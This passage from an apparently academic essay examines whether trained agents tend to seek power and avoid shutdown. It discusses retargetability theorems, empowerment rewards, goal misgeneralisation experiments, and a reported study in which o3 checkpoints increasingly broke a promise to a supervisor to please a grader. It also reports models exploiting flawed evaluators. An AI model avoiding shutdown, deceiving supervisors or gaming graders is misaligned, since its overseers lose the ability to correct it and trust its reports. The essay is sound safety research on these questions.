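Turner's dissertation also contains a more cautious extension of the 2021 theorems. He calls a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if, from every state, its average loss per step is at most $\varepsilon$, with later steps discounted. An agent that follows such policies has at most $\varepsilon$ less POWER than an optimal agent in the same state. If one action leads to more POWER than another for optimal agents, the same is true for $\varepsilon$-optimal agents as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the difference in POWER.

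In the four-state example, a live state has a POWER of 4/5 and the off state has 1/2, so the result covers any agent whose loss is below 0.3. The threshold is this high only because shutdown is permanent. For a move that a patient agent can undo in one step, the difference in POWER is tiny, so the result covers only agents whose loss is smaller than that difference. Turner writes that $\varepsilon$ may be extremely small and that these results don't seem very interesting in practice. He recommends retargetability as the more practical extension.

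He proves a similar result for actions. If one action is optimal more often than another, then for a small enough $\varepsilon$ it is also $\varepsilon$-optimal more often. But he warns that this only measures how often some $\varepsilon$-optimal policy takes that action, and an agent may follow a different $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

The four-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Shutting down is acceptable if no live state's reward exceeds the off state's by more than $\varepsilon$, which happens with probability

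$$\int_0^1 \min(1,\,x+\varepsilon)^3\,dx = \varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon^4}{4}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, shutting down is acceptable about 55% of the time. Staying on is acceptable about 94% of the time, but an agent that shut down whenever doing so was acceptable would be off in most cases. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability of shutdown is at most 26%, compared with 25% for an optimal agent.

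Small errors therefore barely change the conclusion if they are small in every state, including states the agent rarely visits. A good average score in training doesn't guarantee that errors are small in those rarely visited states.

### What the vote still leaves out

Theorem 3.6 applies to many more agents than the 2021 theorems do, but it still gives every permutation equal weight. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise notes that the tendency holds across objectives and isn't a fact about any fixed agent. Thorstad focuses on the 2021 paper, but he expects many of his objections to apply to the theorems that extend it. His question about how easily an agent could have had different goals certainly applies to them.

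The definition of multiple retargetability can partly account for what designers want, because it lets us rule out implausible settings. Suppose designers only write reward functions that give the off state the highest reward. In the four-state example, this leaves 6 of the 24 permutations, all of which favour shutdown. Any swap that gives a live state the highest reward produces a reward function we have ruled out, so the second condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. But the theorem doesn't establish which reward functions are plausible. Someone has to supply that separately, and it is what Thorstad wants to know.

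The theorem holds up better against the objection that agents may not pursue their reward. When we apply it to training, $\theta$ is the reward function, and $f(B\mid\theta)$ is the probability that training on $\theta$ produces a policy that ends up in $B$. This assumes nothing about what the agent wants. The reward could shape the policy quite indirectly, as long as permuting the rewards changes where the resulting agents end up.

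Showing that it does is difficult. Turner and Tadepalli give a full proof for only one learner, the bandit. For highly capable agents, they suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, though they call this speculation. They also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches one with a power-seeking tendency will usually show the same tendency after a finite time. They don't yet see how to apply the theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, which is arguably where the most worrying agents would operate.

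### Applying the theorem to an empowerment reward

The retargetability theorem drops the assumption of optimality, but it doesn't strengthen the argument from empowerment, because we have to know what the trained agents do before we can use it. If we fix the empowerment reward, we have only one setting. If training with it produces agents that tend to stay on, the theorem's conditions hold trivially, and its conclusion is that these agents tend to stay on. If the agents tend to shut down, there is no other setting to switch to, and the theorem doesn't apply.

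We could permute the empowerment reward like any other reward function. But in the four-state example, the other three members of its orbit don't reward empowerment, because they assign 2 to the off state and 0 to one of the live states. They add nothing to the direct comparison between 2 bits of empowerment in a live state and 0 in the off state.

Designers can, however, vary which variables count as control in an empowerment reward. In the simulated ant experiments, the empowerment policy went to the centre of the arena when all the features counted, and to the ball when only the ball's position did. This looks like retargeting by changing the list of variables.

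That is an inference from two experiments that Ji and colleagues ran for other purposes, and nobody has shown that the choice of variables meets the conditions of Theorem 3.6. To show this, researchers would have to classify destinations as having less or more power without using the empowerment score. They would then need $n$ ways of swapping variables that together turn each list leading to a low-power destination into $n$ different lists leading to higher-power ones. In the ant experiments, it isn't clear that either the centre or the ball has less power than the other.

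Being able to redirect the agent also wouldn't be enough to produce a majority. Suppose that in the version of Dreamland with five connected off states and only one way in, each off state shows a different picture on the machine's screen, which is blank while the machine is on. We can reward the agent for one-step control over either the picture or its position, counting all the off states as one position.

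| What counts as control | Live state | Off state | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 bits | 0 bits | Stay on |
| Picture on the screen | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | Shut down |

Swapping the two variables reverses the agent's choice, so the reward is simply retargetable from shutdown to staying on. It is also retargetable in the other direction, and the two cases are split evenly between the outcomes. The theorem would give a clear majority for staying on only if many more lists of variables led to it than to shutdown. Nobody has counted these lists for a realistic environment, and researchers don't pick their variables at random anyway.

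### Which objection this answers

Retargetability helps most with the objection that trained agents aren't optimal, and it needs no empowerment reward. Satisficers, a simple learner and even agents that minimise their utility can have the tendencies that were proved for optimal agents in 2021. Critics therefore can't dismiss those tendencies just because training falls short of the optimum. They need a more specific reason to think that changing the reward wouldn't redirect an agent towards outcomes that require power. For DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*, that reason is poor exploration, but it becomes less convincing as algorithms improve.

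For shutdown, critics may still have such a reason. The reward for being off can't affect an agent that never enters the off state during training, just as the value of a sword can't affect a learner that never finds one. Permuting the rewards would change what the agent learns about the states it visits, but its experience still wouldn't teach it what being off is worth. Its choice when it first meets an off switch would depend on how its training generalises. An agent trained on empowerment could be in the same position.

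## Whether the trained agent keeps pursuing empowerment in new situations

Premise 4 of the argument from empowerment is that an agent trained on an empowerment reward keeps seeking empowerment outside training. A high training score doesn't establish this, because agents that pursue different things can earn the same score. The difference may show only when their surroundings change.

### What a reward does to an agent

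In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so we can't infer from the reward what the trained agent will want. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens habits such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

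Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doubts that training will usually produce such agents.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always comes with it. If the goal is the only red object in sight, for example, training an agent to reach the goal also trains it to reach red objects. Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find an optimal policy, but Turner thinks these proofs have little bearing on real agents, which can't safely try every action.

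Premise 4 can hold even if the agent isn't a reward optimizer. An agent that cared about having options would seek power even if it knew nothing about the empowerment estimator, whereas one that cared about the reward signal itself might be content to rig the estimator. Turner's main conclusion therefore doesn't undermine premise 4, but his point about selection might. In Crafter, wood and tools were correlated with empowerment, so training selected for gathering them too.

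The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly from experience, without planning. Turner also says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which matters.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of an agent pursuing the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

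Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that just ran into obstacles would be showing a loss of ability instead.

An agent can often succeed at a task without pursuing the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignores the coin collects it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it died or got stuck less often. Similarly, an agent that pursues only wood could score well on empowerment in any world where wood provides options.

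A little variety in training can prevent the mistake. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the spot the critic valued most. The actor and critic therefore didn't seem to share one mistaken goal, and the critic's estimates would have been a poor guide to what the agent would do.

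Their experiment with keys and chests bears more directly on the worry that an agent rewarded for empowerment might hoard wood. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen display of its inventory.

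Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins for the intended goal that are simpler or that provide more frequent feedback. By that standard, empowerment is less likely to be learned than a goal like reaching a coin, because the coin is visible on the screen and the number of different futures an agent could bring about is not. Possible stand-ins for empowerment, such as wood or the centre of an arena, are also visible. This is a reason to expect stand-ins, but it isn't evidence that any particular agent learned one.

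### How often training must separate the reward from a stand-in

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show when training can leave an agent pursuing a stand-in goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the stand-in loses some of the intended reward, with all returns scaled between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the stand-in loses at most 1 in these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at this agent's policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. After training, the agent may do very badly in an environment where such levels are common.

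The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so the researchers also trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents pursued the stand-in until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so no single threshold seems to work for every task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy called minimax regret, in which an adversary picks the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If a mouse heads for the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, the adversary picks more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this objective falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels.

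In practice, the remedy depended on knowing the best possible return. The most advanced version, which calculated it exactly, worked at every nonzero share tested. When the same method had to estimate it from the agent's best result so far, it did worse than standard training in a maze with keys and chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance.

The remedy would be hard to apply in Crafter because nobody can calculate the best possible empowerment return there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want agents to pursue the goal their designers intended, which usually makes them safer. If the remedy worked with an empowerment reward, however, it would make premise 4 true.

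### What agents learned in later experiments

Agents seem to acquire fairly consistent goals, and not at random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 on one object and then another. The researchers then offered every agent a choice between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, which included colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

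The agent's choices between new objects were mostly consistent, even though nothing in the training rewarded such consistency. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on an agent's choices in some pairs, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to pursue evidently depends on details of the training that are hard to judge in advance.

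Brown and Young also found that agents kept valuing features from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If a feature appeared in both goals, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new features. Under the proposal to train a policy on empowerment first and give it a task later, a preference for keeping options open could similarly outlast the task training. But these agents learned to value visible objects, and no one has shown that a preference for control persists in the same way.

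A pretrained language model already knows what a grader is (the program that scores its answers), so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about pleasing it. Turner's essay left this possibility open. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

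Each copy of the model received further training on invented documents about what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while the leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these were swapped. The model then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

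| Copy of the model | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend for harmless habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

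Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three out of four tests. They attribute this to the model's weak training rather than to the method. Whichever is responsible, the change in scores during training is more convincing than any single score.

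This result shows that reinforcement learning can tie a model's behaviour more closely to its beliefs about how its work will be scored. It isn't quite the behaviour that Turner doubted, because breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader, so the model never had to choose between reward and completing the task. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

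Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found signs of this even before models regularly exploited a flawed reward. The models first learned to predict what the scoring system would accept. When the researchers changed the evaluator, the models shifted to exploiting whichever flaw still earned reward.

A language model trained on estimated empowerment could learn to pursue whatever it thinks the estimator will score highly. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval such a model was pursuing is undefined. Its training score would then be a poor predictor of whether it still sought control.

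### Counting the goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to predict what an agent will do without knowing which goal it learned. They accept that the goal may differ from the training reward and that training rules out many goals. They then apply Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem only to the goals that remain.

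The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or do something else. It never visited the off state in training either, so it never received a reward for being off. Krakovna and Kramar assume all rewards are at least zero. They also count the off state's reward only once, when the agent enters it, whereas the 2021 paper counted it at every step the agent stayed there.

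Let $x$ be the off state's reward and $y$ the reward of some live state that the agent can reach and then keep returning to. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to that live state, with later visits discounted. Shutting down has a return of $\gamma x$, and going to the live state has a return of at least $\gamma y V$. If shutting down is optimal, then

$$\gamma x \ge \gamma y V.$$

For a patient enough agent, $V$ is greater than 1, so $x$ must be greater than $y$ (unless both are zero, in which case swapping them changes nothing). When we swap the two rewards, the live state has the larger one, and

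$$\gamma x V > \gamma x > \gamma y.$$

The agent now does better by staying on. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is still compatible with training.

If there are $n$ such live states, each goal that favours shutdown gives $n$ others that favour staying on. No two swaps produce the same goal, because the off state's reward is higher than that of any of the $n$ live states, and each swap moves it to a different one. So if $k$ goals in an orbit favour shutdown, at least $nk$ favour staying on. The share that avoids shutdown is at least

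$$\frac{nk}{k+nk}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose an agent trained elsewhere arrives in state A of the four-state example. It can reach and revisit A, B and C, so $n=3$, and at least three quarters of the compatible goals favour staying on. The 2021 count gave the same fraction, 18 out of 24 permutations, but here it is only a lower bound.

### How much the assumptions decide

The real share can be far higher because the off state pays only once. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal only if every live state's reward is at most $(1-\gamma)x$. The probability of this is

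$$\int_0^1 \big((1-\gamma)x\big)^3\,dx=\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{4}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, that is 1 in 4,000. If the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, the agent is penalised at every step it stays on, so shutting down is better for most goals.

| Rewards | How often the off state's reward counts | Goals that favour shutdown at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | At every step | 25% |
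| Between 0 and 1 | Once | 0.025% |
| Between −1 and 0 | Once | 86% |

The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that rewards aren't negative, which may be false. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent received a reward of −0.1 for nearly every step, a penalty designers often use to encourage speed. A learned goal needn't copy the signs of the training reward, but we can't assume that it has no negative values.

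Two of the other assumptions are less troubling. Like the earlier theorems, this one covers only finite worlds. It also needs a high discount rate, because distant live states count towards $n$ only if the agent is patient. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a state and then stays there, $V$ is about 0.7 at $\gamma=0.8$ and 3.9 at $\gamma=0.9$, so the condition is met only at $\gamma=0.9$.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function, and their proof has the agent act optimally for it in a state it has never seen. This is a strong assumption, because we have least reason to expect optimal behaviour in unfamiliar states. The proof needs optimality even though the retargetability theorem it applies does not.

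Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Their own example, CoinRun, is evidence against this. If training chose at random between the coin and the end of the level, some agents should have gone for the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of mistake each time they repeated the training with a different random seed. Brown and Young's results also suggest that salient features and early training make some goals much more likely than others.

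A more basic problem is that a network is unlikely to learn the goal produced by swapping the rewards of two unfamiliar states, even though that goal fits the training equally well. An agent that has learned to go right has, in effect, a rule that also covers new levels, whereas a swap produces a goal such as "go right, except on these two screens". Turner's example of the network that learned to add illustrates the same problem.

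The last assumption is that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. This holds when the agent moves to a completely separate environment, but it would normally fail for an office robot that declines to shut down, because the robot would go back to its familiar office.

The proof also seems to need the new state to be unreachable during training, an assumption Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose the agent could have reached the new state during training but never did. A swap that makes the new state more valuable might then make going there better than what the agent did in training. The new reward function would no longer be compatible with the agent's training behavior, so we couldn't count it.

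Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and hope that others will relax them. Their theorem shows that goals that favour avoiding shutdown can be consistent with good behaviour in training. But I don't think we can read $n/(n+1)$ as the probability that a real trained agent will avoid shutdown.

### Empowerment itself or a stand-in

An empowerment reward can make this counting unnecessary only if the agent learned to pursue empowerment itself. In the four-state example, such an agent stays on regardless of what most compatible goals would favour.

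The agent still has to recognise that an unfamiliar off state would leave it without options. The policy SEE trained in Crafter doesn't calculate empowerment when it acts, so it can pursue empowerment in a new situation only if it has learned something general about what gives an agent options.

If the agent learned to pursue a proxy for empowerment, its behaviour depends on which proxy it learned. Suppose we put it in a new world with a room that is full of wood and has no exit, and a switch that turns the agent off.

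| What the agent learned to pursue | Sealed room full of wood | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Having many options | Stays out | Avoids it |
| Gathering more wood | May go in | Avoids it, if it knows that being off would stop the gathering |
| Staying near the ball | No reason to go in unless the ball is there | No reason to avoid it if the ball will stay put |

Like the chess robot, the wood-gatherer avoids shutdown because it needs to be on to achieve its goal. The agent that likes to be near the ball may have no reason to avoid shutdown, because it can be near the ball while switched off. To say what agents would usually do when we don't know which goals they learned in place of empowerment, we would again have to count how many possible goals lead to each behavior, which the empowerment reward was meant to avoid.

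Testing agents in new worlds can't distinguish these cases if the new worlds follow the old rules. The Crafter agents played on new maps, but wood was still useful for making tools on all of them. A better test would make wood useless, or seal off the places where it is plentiful, and run the trained policy without further training. For the ant, researchers could move the walls so that the centre of the arena offered less control than somewhere else.

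Waiting in a good position doesn't show that an agent has learned a stand-in for its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The function rewarded getting close to success, so the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment could also stay on the ladder forever, even if it had learned its reward perfectly.

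Including shutdown in training would remove some of the uncertainty. With a task reward, designers could also reward the agent for accepting shutdown and include enough of these cases for it to learn to do so. With a pure empowerment reward, the agent would earn 0 bits each time it entered the off state, so the extra experience would teach it to avoid shutdown more reliably.

### The dispute over Cannell's proposal

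Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, suggests a way to avoid the problem of stand-ins in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He wants AI systems to maximise human empowerment, and argues that a selfish system would need almost the same design. It would learn a model of the world, predict where its plans would lead, and pass its own predicted state to an empowerment estimator. The estimate would be the main input to the utility function it uses to choose plans. An altruistic system would pass other people's predicted states to the estimator instead.

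In the discussion that followed, a critic questioned whether training a system on a proxy for empowerment would make it want empowerment. The critic's main example was humans. Fear of heights protects people from falls that would leave them with fewer options, and high status gives them more. But people usually just want to avoid the edge of the cliff or to have their neighbours' respect, not to gain empowerment. If evolution in some sense trained people on an approximation of empowerment, it produced a collection of stand-ins for it, which can mislead people in a new environment.

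Cannell replied that empowerment is the utility function from the start in his design, so he wasn't claiming that a system would learn to want it from a proxy. He also disagreed about people, arguing that infants learn to control their limbs and then their parents' behaviour through one general drive for control, and that the desire for status grows out of that drive.

Cannell and the critic agreed that something has to connect the simple signals available early in learning to the concepts of a mature mind. Cannell tentatively suggested that crude built-in detectors are active at the same times as the matching learned concepts, which lets the brain link the two. The critic asked how to compute such a signal for an AI system in the real world, and whether we could write the code today. Cannell had no worked-out answer and called his account of how the brain does it a vague guess.

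I think the critic is right about agents like those in Crafter. Their reward shaped a policy that no longer uses the estimator, so whether they pursue empowerment depends on what the policy learned. Cannell's reply is stronger for the design he describes, a planner that estimates its empowerment before every choice. Such a planner keeps making those estimates in new situations, so premise 4 is close to true by construction.

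The weak point is then the estimator of empowerment. Cannell notes that if empowerment measures control over what an agent observes, standing in front of a mirror can score very highly, since every movement changes the view. He prefers to measure control over the state of the world. A naive estimate of that would still count options the agent could never find, such as the keystrokes that would give it billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. To estimate its empowerment correctly, a system also has to understand that someone could unplug the wire that carries its outputs.

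Cannell expects powerful systems to overcome these problems because they will need realistic models of themselves anyway. That is plausible for knowledge about the world, such as what unplugging the wire would do, but less clear for the definition of empowerment. A planner might correctly predict that a mirror gives it no useful control and still stand in front of it, if its utility function counts what it sees.

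Cannell also thinks that nearly all long-term goals lead an agent to seek empowerment. If so, an agent that pursues a stand-in would end up seeking empowerment as well, and the difference between the two would matter less. But his claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, and the empowerment reward was supposed to let us avoid the question of whether that thesis holds for trained agents.
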